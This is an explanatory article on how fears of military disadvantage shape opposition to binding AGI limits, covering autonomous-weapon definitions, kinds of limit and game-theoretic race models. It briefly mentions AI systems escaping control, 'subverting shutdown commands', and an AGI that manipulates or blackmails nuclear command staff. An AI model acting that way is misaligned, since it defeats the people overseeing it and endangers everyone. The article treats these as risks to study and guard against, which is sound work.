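# Military Advantage and the Political Opposition to Binding Limits on Artificial General Intelligence

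## What would binding limits on AGI be?

Binding limits on artificial general intelligence (AGI) are legally enforceable restrictions on how people may build and use very capable AI systems and on how those systems may behave. Most are still only proposals. Supporters argue that a system which may one day escape its makers' control needs limits that a company cannot drop when they become inconvenient. Opponents reply that a state which accepts such limits will lose, commercially or on the battlefield, to a state that does not. The dispute involves defence contracts as well as laws and weapons treaties, and participants often use the same words to mean different things.

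### AGI, superintelligence and autonomous weapons

AGI, broadly, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but researchers have not agreed on a test for it. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, describes it as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) offers a more measurable standard, requiring a machine to equal or surpass a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its mental skills. It proposes giving machines the test batteries that psychologists give to people. The approach is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which draws on more than a century of test results to divide human intelligence into separate abilities, such as reading and writing or mental speed. A model has to reach the adult level across all of these abilities, so great knowledge cannot make up for a poor memory.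 *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that the systems of 2024 and 2025 fell short of that standard, with long-term memory storage among their worst gaps.

The same paper notes that it is unclear whether a system that performs well only when a person prompts it would count as AGI, although the worry about losing control mostly concerns systems that act on their own initiative. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects most current definitions, partly because human cognition is itself not general and partly because nobody can measure whether a system meets them. A law limiting AGI would need a clear, measurable definition, because a prosecutor would have to prove that a company had built what the law forbids.

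Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in most fields. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, uses the term for AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks", as Hardin (2026) puts it in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill they introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, sets a lower threshold. It includes systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, which would cover AGI too. The Trump administration uses the term even more loosely, and since September 2026 has applied "super intelligence" to AI in general. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare that month, he listed "superintelligence" among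 the things that had already made cheap precision strikes common, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

An autonomous weapon need not be intelligent in any of these senses. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, defines it as a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (DefenseScoop, 2023). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft on lethal autonomous weapon systems from government experts who meet under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), defines it similarly. The draft still counts a weapon as autonomous if an operator has set the parameters of its targets beforehand.

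Autonomous weapons can work with little intelligence. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to detect and destroy enemy radar emitters since the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that it arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. Russia's V2U drone, which Ukrainian intelligence says Russia deployed in February 2025, reportedly uses AI to pick targets even where jamming has cut its radio link. Neither drone could draft a letter or plan a supply route, so a prohibition on superintelligence would leave both lawful. Prohibiting autonomous weapons, in turn, would not stop anyone from training a larger language model.

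The subjects do overlap in military planning and targeting, where armed forces now want to use general models, the same kind of system that developers hope to turn into AGI. The defence contractor Scale AI describes a future of "agentic warfare", in which AI agents would digest intelligence, propose courses of action to commanders and carry out tasks in several steps. An agent may recommend a target without firing on it, and Just Security considers it unclear where such uses fall under the Pentagon's definitions. The subjects also overlap because some people fear that the first state with AGI will dominate the rest. On this view, AGI would bring a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on its rivals, so a rule about training runs in a commercial data centre would also affect military power. This is a forecast, and people draw opposite policies from it. Some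 conclude that their country must build AGI first, and others that nobody should build it.

### Who is in the loop

Debates about autonomous weapons center on human control, the requirement that people make, or can stop, decisions to use force. States disagree on how much control is enough. A weapon with a human "in the loop" attacks only targets that an operator has chosen or approved. With a human "on the loop", the weapon chooses and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody supervises the weapon after activation. The first arrangement roughly matches what the Pentagon calls "semi-autonomous". The Pentagon counts the other two as autonomous, so an autonomous weapon may still have a human supervisor.

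The same hardware can move between these categories. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone, which can recognise and track targets by itself, with an operator "on the loop". But in a 2023 interview, its chief executive said that the operator must make the final decision to attack, which puts the human back in the loop. Just Security concludes that autonomy depends on what a military chooses to permit as well as on engineering. This makes a rule harder to enforce by inspecting weapons, since a permitted drone and a prohibited one may differ only in procedure, or perhaps in software.

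The distinction is even harder to draw when the target is a group. Under the Pentagon directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the swarm then hunts for them one by one, it is hard to say whether a person or the software has selected each target. The CCW experts discussed the same problem in 2026, and an automatic United Nations transcript of their talks records an understanding that a group that military personnel have themselves determined differs from a class of targets within which the weapon makes its own choice and so remains autonomous.

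Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that American policy does not require a human in the loop, though officials and commentators often suppose that it does. The directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that US diplomats described in 2016 as deliberately open because the right level varies with the setting. Practice may also be shifting. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026 carried by NDTV, the US military's revised targeting doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both can be true, since the doctrine concerns future systems and the official was describing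 current ones. But the official was describing a practice, which a later secretary could change without breaking any rule.

### Four kinds of limit

Proposals to restrict powerful AI differ in what they restrict, and the people who must obey differ accordingly.

Built-in limits are restrictions that developers train or program into a model, so that it refuses certain tasks or accepts shutdown. The standard example is a model that stops when its operator orders it to, even halfway through a task. A model has no legal duties, so any obligation has to rest on the developer. Where no law requires the limit, only the developer enforces it, and the developer can train it away in the next version. Sanders and Casar would make a federal agency responsible for enforcement, including supervising the removal of capabilities such as "subverting shutdown commands".

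Use restrictions limit what customers may do with a model without changing its abilities. They are usually terms in a contract. In February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, quarrelled with the Pentagon over the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons, among other matters. Such terms bind the customer, here a government department, and the company can enforce them by withholding service or going to court. They are weak because the customer must first agree to them. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads a presidential memorandum of June 2026 as an order to end government contracts with AI companies that "wish to limit how the government uses their products".

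Development limits apply earlier, to what anyone may build or how fast. They include computing thresholds, licences, pauses and outright bans. The Sanders and Casar bill, for example, would impose a ban on every person and company under US jurisdiction. A new cabinet-level agency would enforce it, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Drafters must choose what triggers a limit. People worry about capabilities, such as matching human performance, but nobody can test for these with confidence until the system exists. Computing power is easier to count in advance. A Senate bill of 2025, S. 2938, defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as one whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, according to the summary on Congress Docket. This threshold is clear, but it is a rather poor guide to danger because better methods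 can produce the same abilities with less computation.

Rules on autonomous weapons bind states and, through them, their armed forces. Under the experts' draft of December 2025, states could not use an autonomous weapon whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. They should also restrict the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon may make by itself. Weapons should be built so that they cannot change their mission significantly without human intervention and so that people can deactivate them in time. Each state would enforce the rules itself by preventing and suppressing violations by people under its jurisdiction, and the draft provides for no international inspectors. The draft is provisional, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a newer version from June 2026. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that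 Russia and the United States were among the states that oppose any new binding instrument because they consider existing law sufficient.

### Binding and voluntary

A limit is binding if breaking it has legal consequences. A pledge is voluntary, so a company that abandons one may lose customers or employees, but no court will punish it. Contracts bind only the parties that sign them, a statute binds everyone within its scope, and a treaty binds the states that join. Even a binding law may contain a national-security exemption, a clause that excludes military or intelligence uses, so the law may restrict companies without restricting the armed forces.

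The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* falls somewhere between the two. It binds the department's own personnel but does not govern private industry. Senior officials can waive its review process, and the executive can rewrite it without Congress. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defence secretary, 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. This flexibility is useful to the military because weapons change faster than statutes. Human Rights Watch (2023), writing with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, instead urged Washington to restrict the waivers, adopt national law on autonomous weapons and work for a treaty.

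### Where the calls for limits came from

The campaign against autonomous weapons came first. In April 2013, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which sought to ban such weapons before they became common. It was concerned with whether a machine should decide to kill, largely regardless of how intelligent the machine was.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) sought to limit the training of general models. Dated 22 March and eventually signed more than 31,000 times, it called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". The letter first asked laboratories to pause voluntarily, but called on governments to impose a moratorium if they did not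 act quickly. It explicitly allowed other AI research to continue.

FLI's statement on superintelligence, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on 22 October 2025, called for a prohibition with no fixed end date. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The AI Safety Newsletter counted over 50,000 signatories early on. They included a figure from the defence establishment, Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. In a poll FLI released with the statement, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The figure comes from a campaigning organisation and measures opinion on a conditional ban without reference to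 a rival country.

The signatories described the demand differently. One, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. In practice, how much the two descriptions differ depends on whether anyone can meet the two conditions, and the statement did not specify who would decide that.

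## Why might safety cost military advantage?

The case against limits centers on a rival country, which FLI's 2025 poll did not mention. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that most critics of a moratorium on superintelligence call it unworkable rather than undesirable. These critics argue that if one state stops, another will continue and gain the advantage. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute noted that the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with over $53 billion of investment, shortly after FLI's statement.

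The argument that safety reduces military advantage assumes that precautions slow a state down and that the slower state loses power as a result. Theorists have modeled both premises, and small changes in the models' assumptions can reverse the conclusion.

### The security dilemma

The underlying problem is the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1978. A state that arms for its own protection can make its neighbours feel less safe. They arm in response, and the first state ends up no safer than before. This can happen even if nobody intends to attack.

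*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI in a set of essays for RAND, an American research organisation, and Perry World House, an international affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Sarah Kreps's essay explains that a state that cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is meant for defence or attack assumes the worst and expands its own forces, which the rival interprets in the same way. Each side also fears that the other will be stronger later, so striking early can start to look sensible. Kreps's example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

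AI makes the problem worse because its progress lies in datasets, private code and computing clusters, which outsiders cannot observe as easily as they can count missiles. Companies also do much of the leading work on their own schedules, so a product launch may alarm a government's rivals even though the government did not plan it.

Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, and that a faster race might be safer if it took place in the open. But she assumes that governments can observe test results and the scale of training, and she concedes that a state which discloses its progress could lose to one that hides it. Her argument therefore supports openness more clearly than speed.

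Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the same volume that speed itself weakens safety. By 2025, outside experts often had only days or weeks to test a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage accepts that better testing procedures explain part of the change, but notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each reserved the right in their safety policies to relax safeguards if competitors did so. He also expects faster progress than Kreps, who assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which would mean a long and dangerous period of uncertainty. Brundage expects AI to do almost all valuable computer work by the end of 2027, which would leave little time to make up for the safety work companies had skipped.

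### A game with two states

A simple game shows when fear of a rival should lead a state to race. Two states each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race, without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs are invented. If both restrain development, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2, because both have spent resources on racing and neither has gained a lead.

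Racing also risks a catastrophe that would harm both states, such as losing control of an AI system. The probability is 0.10 if one state races and 0.12 if both do. If the catastrophe would reduce each state's payoff by L, each state's expected payoff falls by the probability times L.

| Cost of catastrophe (L) | Both restrain, each gets | Racing alone | Restraining alone | Both race, each gets |
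|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 3 | 2 | −1 | −0.4 |
| 60 | 3 | −2 | −5 | −5.2 |

At L = 5, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, the state gets 3.5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, it gets 1.4 by racing and 0.5 by holding back. So both race and get 1.4 each, although both could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term a Dutch minister has used about limits on military AI. Trust does not solve it, because a state that fully trusts its rival to hold back still gains by racing. An agreement would need to change the payoffs, for example by penalising a state that broke it.

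At L = 20, each state does best by matching its rival. If the rival restrains, restraint yields 3 and racing yields 2; if the rival races, restraint yields −1 and racing yields −0.4. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each chase a hare if they doubt the others. A state should restrain if it thinks its rival is more than 37.5% likely to do the same. At L = 12, that threshold rises to about 79%. Inspections that verify restraint can therefore make it rational for both states, if they raise each side's confidence above the threshold.

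The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt at L = 10, where the added risk cancels the extra point that a state earns by racing alone. L must exceed 50 before restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does. This second threshold is higher because a state whose rival is already racing faces a 0.10 probability of catastrophe even if it holds back, and joining the race raises that only to 0.12.

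*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases its whole account of the AGI race on this effect. In standard investment theory, a firm should wait when a mistake would be costly and irreversible. Waiting offers a state little protection in an AGI race, because a rival's mistake would ruin both of them. The shared catastrophe therefore cancels out when each state compares racing with waiting. In the game above, if the probability of catastrophe were 0.12 whether one state raced or both did, no value of L would make a state hold back while its rival raced. A government may thus sincerely believe that AGI could be catastrophic and still race towards it.

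Roussel and colleagues analyse a more general game, in which one state may be ahead of the other, the advantage of winning varies and nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible. In the game, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and losing control can do more harm than a safe win does good. They find four possible situations. Both states race if they fear the rival's victory more than catastrophe, which is most likely when they are nearly level. Both pause if they fear catastrophe enough. Between these two situations is a stag hunt, where the outcome depends on trust. The fourth situation arises only when the states are unequal. The leader pauses because it fears catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. A smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain, and so does moderate uncertainty about the technology.

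The paper acknowledges that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited but argues that it is growing as people become more worried about losing control. Much of the evidence for this comes from expert statements and opinion polls, but the outcome of the game depends on what governments believe. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with FLI, and the paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

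Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes rivals more likely to race, and that advocates of racing probably overestimate the gains. The simple prisoner's dilemma leaves out the first effect because both states choose at the same time. If a rival copied whatever it saw the other state do, that state's choice at L = 5 would be between a payoff of 3 for mutual restraint and 1.4 for mutual racing, so it would do better by showing restraint. This holds only if the rival can see the restraint and is willing to copy it.

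### The race model

States and companies also choose how many precautions to take while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models this choice, and later work on AI races often starts from its model.

In one model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first, so precautions reduce a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Capability mostly decides the race when *µ* is large, but a team can gain a lot by reducing precautions when *µ* is small.

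A team receives 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The solution is the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But its AI is also more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, a loss of *ε*/*n*. At equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*). The other two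 cases use the same reasoning.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *µ*/(*en*) | 1 − *µ*/(*en*) if *µ* < *en*; otherwise 0 |
| Only its own capability, *x* | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *nµ*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] if *µ* < *en* − *e* + 1; otherwise (*en* − *e* + 1)<sup>*n*</sup>/[(*n* + 1)*µ*<sup>*n*</sup>] |
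| Everyone's capability | *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is the leader's margin over the second team | 1 − *µ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)] if *µ* < *e*; otherwise add (*µ* − *e*)<sup>*n*+1</sup>/[*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*<sup>*n*</sup>] to this |

With two teams, enmity (*e*) of 1 and *µ* = 2, the probability of disaster is zero if no team knows any team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows everyone's. With five teams, the probabilities rise to 60%, 67% and 67%. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, they are zero, 19% and 23%. These percentages follow from the model's formulas and are not estimates of real danger.

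In the model, lower enmity always reduces the risk unless the risk is already zero. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging their projects. Governments that see each other as enemies may do the opposite. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable, which corresponds to an enmity value, *e*, close to 1.

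More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

In the model, the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a leader that can see a close competitor has a reason to drop precautions. But more knowledge can sometimes reduce the danger. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 1, the probability of disaster is 56% if teams know only their own capability and 42% if they know everyone's. The finding that information can increase danger is compatible with Kreps's expectation that transparency will calm rivals, because the two arguments concern different choices. The teams in the model cannot agree to stop, so they can use information only to decide how recklessly to race. In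 a stag hunt, a state can use the same information to confirm that its rival has stopped.

Cutting corners also doesn't change who wins, since in all three cases the most capable team comes first at equilibrium, as it would if every team took full precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives each team's expected payoff, before anyone knows who will win, as expected safety multiplied by a number that depends only on *n* and *e*. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, the payoff is 0.5 each under full safety and about 0.29 each when everyone's capability is public. A team that took full precautions alone could be overtaken, but a rule requiring them of everyone would leave the order unchanged and make every team better off.

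### Objections and extensions

The model assumes that a disaster is equally bad for every team, that only the winner's precautions matter, and that all teams feel the same enmity. It excludes teams that would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory. It also treats the race as a single choice, with no chance to pause or to punish cheating.

Later models relax some of these assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers advance step by step. Those that follow safety procedures pay a cost and move more slowly, and the risk falls only on those that skip them. This assumption fits a drone that crashes on its own side better than an AI that escapes everyone's control, although the paper reports that spreading the harm more widely does not change its results. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) examines how the pattern of competition between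 developers affects a similar race. In its model, developers earn money from intermediate products in every round and the faster developer takes the larger share, so speed is profitable even if nobody finishes the race.

A more basic criticism is that safety and performance may not be opposites. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the model on the LessWrong forum, one commenter suggested that teams might need some safety for their systems to work in the real world at all. A commander has little use for a weapon that ignores orders. If so, the model is wrong to subtract safety from capability at low levels of safety, where more safety would make a team stronger. Only evidence from real systems can show where that range ends.

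In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) distinguishes two reasons developers race. A company that speeds up improves its chance of commercial leadership, and it bears only part of the extra danger it creates. Gan models three companies moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts. In the model, racing companies make this transition in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule on research, chosen to serve their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the probability would fall to 4.1%.

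Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not evidence about real risks. The comparison between policies is more useful. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule. In the main scenario, removing the contest for first place before the other cause closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. That share is 69% with a 25% starting probability, and it also depends on which cause Gan removes first. The model does not work for periods shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of competition then reproduces the assumed research spending.

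Gan also finds that companies would slow to the common pace if they all published their discoveries immediately, since none could get ahead. Armstrong and colleagues find that information about rivals can increase the danger, but the teams in their model learn only how capable a rival is and do not acquire its technology. Gan concedes that real companies publish late and keep some research private. Foreign rivals would also see the published discoveries, so a defence ministry that believes in a decisive lead is unlikely to adopt this policy.

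### Would AGI bring a decisive advantage?

The models do not determine how much a state would gain by winning the race. In the two-state game at L = 20, raising the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 6 raises the net payoff from 2 to 4, which turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on whether the first state with AGI would gain a decisive advantage.

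In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Jim Mitre of RAND argued that safety might cost military advantage (Mitre, 2025). He based the testimony on a paper he had written with Joel Predd. He asked the senators to imagine an AI company whose new model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers. Such a system might find and exploit weaknesses in an enemy's networks so well that a single cyberattack would leave the enemy unable to strike back in kind. Mitre called this a "splendid first cyber strike", an example of a "wonder weapon", and said it could upset the military balance in important regions and speed up the race.

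Mitre presented this as a possibility, and his testimony also contains an argument against racing to be first. He said military history suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than making the breakthrough. A state that reached AGI second could therefore benefit more than the state that got there first, if its armed forces reorganised faster.

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an essay for Perry World House, the political scientist Alex Weisiger expects AGI to bring real military advantages but doubts that they would be decisive. He argues that wonder weapons would meet the same obstacles as earlier inventions. Enemies also make themselves unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist sometimes loses. Germany's conquest of France in 1940, for example, depended on deception, and the Allies could have encircled the attackers if they had understood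 the plan sooner. An AGI might have found the best plan available, but that plan could still have failed.

He sees similar limits on the battlefield. Forces that gather for an attack become a target, while defenders can disperse, hide and give up ground to gain time. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jamming and simple nets. Machines that fight at superhuman speed would also suffer losses, so factories and supply lines would limit what they could achieve. Victory in battle might not bring political control either, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

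Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle. James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would have to provide either a first strike that disarmed a nuclear rival or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles almost simultaneously, and nobody could test the plan beforehand. The defender could add decoys or hide weapons in new places. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous, and an economic boom driven by AGI would not change that.

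The two sides are partly answering different questions. Fearon and Weisiger make a strong case that AGI would not let a state conquer or disarm a nuclear power. Mitre's example is a cyberattack that might shift a regional military balance, and Fearon accepts much of that danger. He writes that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He also thinks that if only one side could disable the other's military networks, its conventional operations could become much stronger, at least for a while. A defence ministry would regard losing a war over Taiwan as a serious defeat even if its state kept its independence.

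The sceptics' case also relies on the defender having time to adapt. Weisiger argues that even an AGI could not reliably reach a system that is physically cut off from other networks. Fearon considers an AGI that gets around this by manipulating or blackmailing the people who run nuclear command systems, and admits he has no answer to it. He does not expect AGI to have such powers, but this is a judgement about what AGI could do to people, and the history of weapons offers little evidence about that.

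Weisiger adds that armed forces could gain many of the benefits of machine speed from AI well short of AGI. If he is right, a limit only on AGI or superintelligence would reduce their military advantage less than its opponents fear. A limit on the narrower systems that guide drones or pick out targets could reduce it more, because those systems already provide much of that speed.

Leaders' beliefs about AGI's military value may matter as much as its actual value. Governments act on the outcomes they expect, so one that wrongly expects AGI to produce a wonder weapon faces the same pressure to race as one that is right to expect it. It might also attack a rival's AGI project, or threaten to sabotage it, before the supposed weapon exists. Weisiger expects the pursuit of military AI to destabilise politics only if leaders accept exaggerated claims about its immediate effects. Officials who describe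 AGI as militarily decisive may therefore help to create a race.

### When the trade-off holds

In theory, a state that accepts limits loses military advantage if the limits delay something its forces could use and a rival keeps the resulting lead long enough to turn it into working weapons. Either condition can fail, because the forbidden system might be too unreliable to use, or the rival might take so long to build factories and train its forces that the first state catches up. Delay matters most between states that are nearly equal, since a clear leader can take some precautions without losing its place.

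A state that slows its AI development for safety can lose military advantage to a rival that keeps going. If both slow down by the same amount, the gap between them stays roughly the same. The trade-off therefore arises mainly when a state acts alone or signs an agreement that the other side can break without detection. A shared limit could still hurt a state that depends more on the restricted technology than its rival does, for instance because it has fewer soldiers.

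Even when restraint would reduce a state's military advantage, racing is the better choice only if that advantage outweighs the extra danger racing creates. A state deciding alone should count only the danger its own choice adds, which may be small if a rival is already racing. When the two states negotiate, the total danger matters, because an agreement could remove all of it.

Governments have options besides racing and stopping. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a paper for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to prioritize avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course development takes, and keeping as many long-term choices open as possible. They advise against both concentrating on winning the race and trying to slow it.

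These theories mostly concern limits on development, not use. A contract that keeps an existing model out of fully autonomous weapons does not slow research on the next model. The armed forces lose whatever those weapons would have achieved, but avoid the harm their errors would have done. Limits built into a model may hinder a commander if they make it refuse a lawful order, but they give the commander more control if they make it accept shutdown.

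## Why do defence institutions resist limits?

Most objections from defence officials concern use restrictions and rules on autonomous weapons, which would affect equipment that armed forces already own or expect to buy soon. Officials argue that forces under such limits would react too slowly, lose their drones to jamming and give up the advantage of fielding many cheap weapons. They also argue that rivals would not comply, that the law of war is sufficient, and that commanders, not software companies, should decide how to fight.

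### Speed, jamming and cheap numbers

In the revised targeting doctrine of April 2026, US military planners expect that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. For example, the crew of a warship under attack by dozens of drones may have seconds to respond to each one. If a sailor has to approve every shot, some drones will get through. In a battle between two drone forces, the side that waits for human approval could lose its weapons before it fires them.

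The argument is strongest for defence, where US policy already accepts it. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), exempts some supervised systems from senior review if they protect crewed ships or occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks. An attack on a fixed target often follows hours of planning, which leaves time for a person to check it. Some targeting experts hope AI will help by comparing proposed targets with public maps and flagging anomalies for a human to review. The doctrine cautions against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". A fast battle between moving forces is harder to regulate, but a rule could limit the area, duration and types of target instead of requiring approval for each shot.

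Jamming is a more practical problem. A drone that needs a radio link becomes useless when the enemy blocks the signal, so a rule requiring live human approval could let the enemy disarm it. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, described jamming as critical to his country's war effort. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) reports that he also singled out Russia's Lancet as particularly hard to defend against. The Lancet is a loitering munition, which circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. It carries a small Nvidia computer that lets it track targets by itself.

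But a person can choose a drone's target before jamming cuts its link to the operator. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. According to Just Security, the drones could then adjust their flight paths and explode on impact even without a signal. However, nobody can call off an attack once the link is gone, which is a bigger problem the longer the drone flies. Jamming is therefore a good reason to let a drone finish an attack that a person has ordered, but a weaker reason to let it search for its own targets.

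Autonomy matters to the argument from numbers because a force that needs one pilot for every drone will soon run out of pilots. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named his project for a new drone command after the Battle of Agincourt in 1415, where English longbowmen defeated a larger French army. The project's leaders want the command to keep "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying enemy equipment that costs more than the weapons used against it. Kratos, an American manufacturer, has claimed that it can build its Valkyrie combat drone for $2–5 million, less than the cost of a crewed aircraft and even some missiles.

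Rivals can buy cheap drones too. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a count of at least 24 models of loitering munition across 16 countries, so an advantage in cost may not last. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, points out that France lost at Agincourt but eventually won the war. Using drones in large numbers clearly requires them to fly and coordinate by themselves, but it less clearly requires them to choose their own targets. One person could in principle approve a group of targets for many drones, but in practice someone who supervises a hundred drones may understand little about each attack. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that "human in the loop" increasingly describes a person who presses a "go" button with minimal insight into what the weapon is doing. A rule that requires human approval would achieve little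 unless it also limited how many drones one person may supervise.

### Would rivals comply?

In its June 2026 memorandum on military AI, the White House claimed that competitors use such systems "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* records a related argument that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. On this view, a treaty would bind only the states that obey it. A country with a free press and independent courts would find it hard to cheat, while a closed state could change a drone's software in secret.

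This is a good argument against a treaty that nobody can verify. It is weaker against limits a state would want anyway, because a drone that attacks friendly troops is a liability whatever the enemy does. It also depends on a claim about rivals that the memorandum does not support with evidence.

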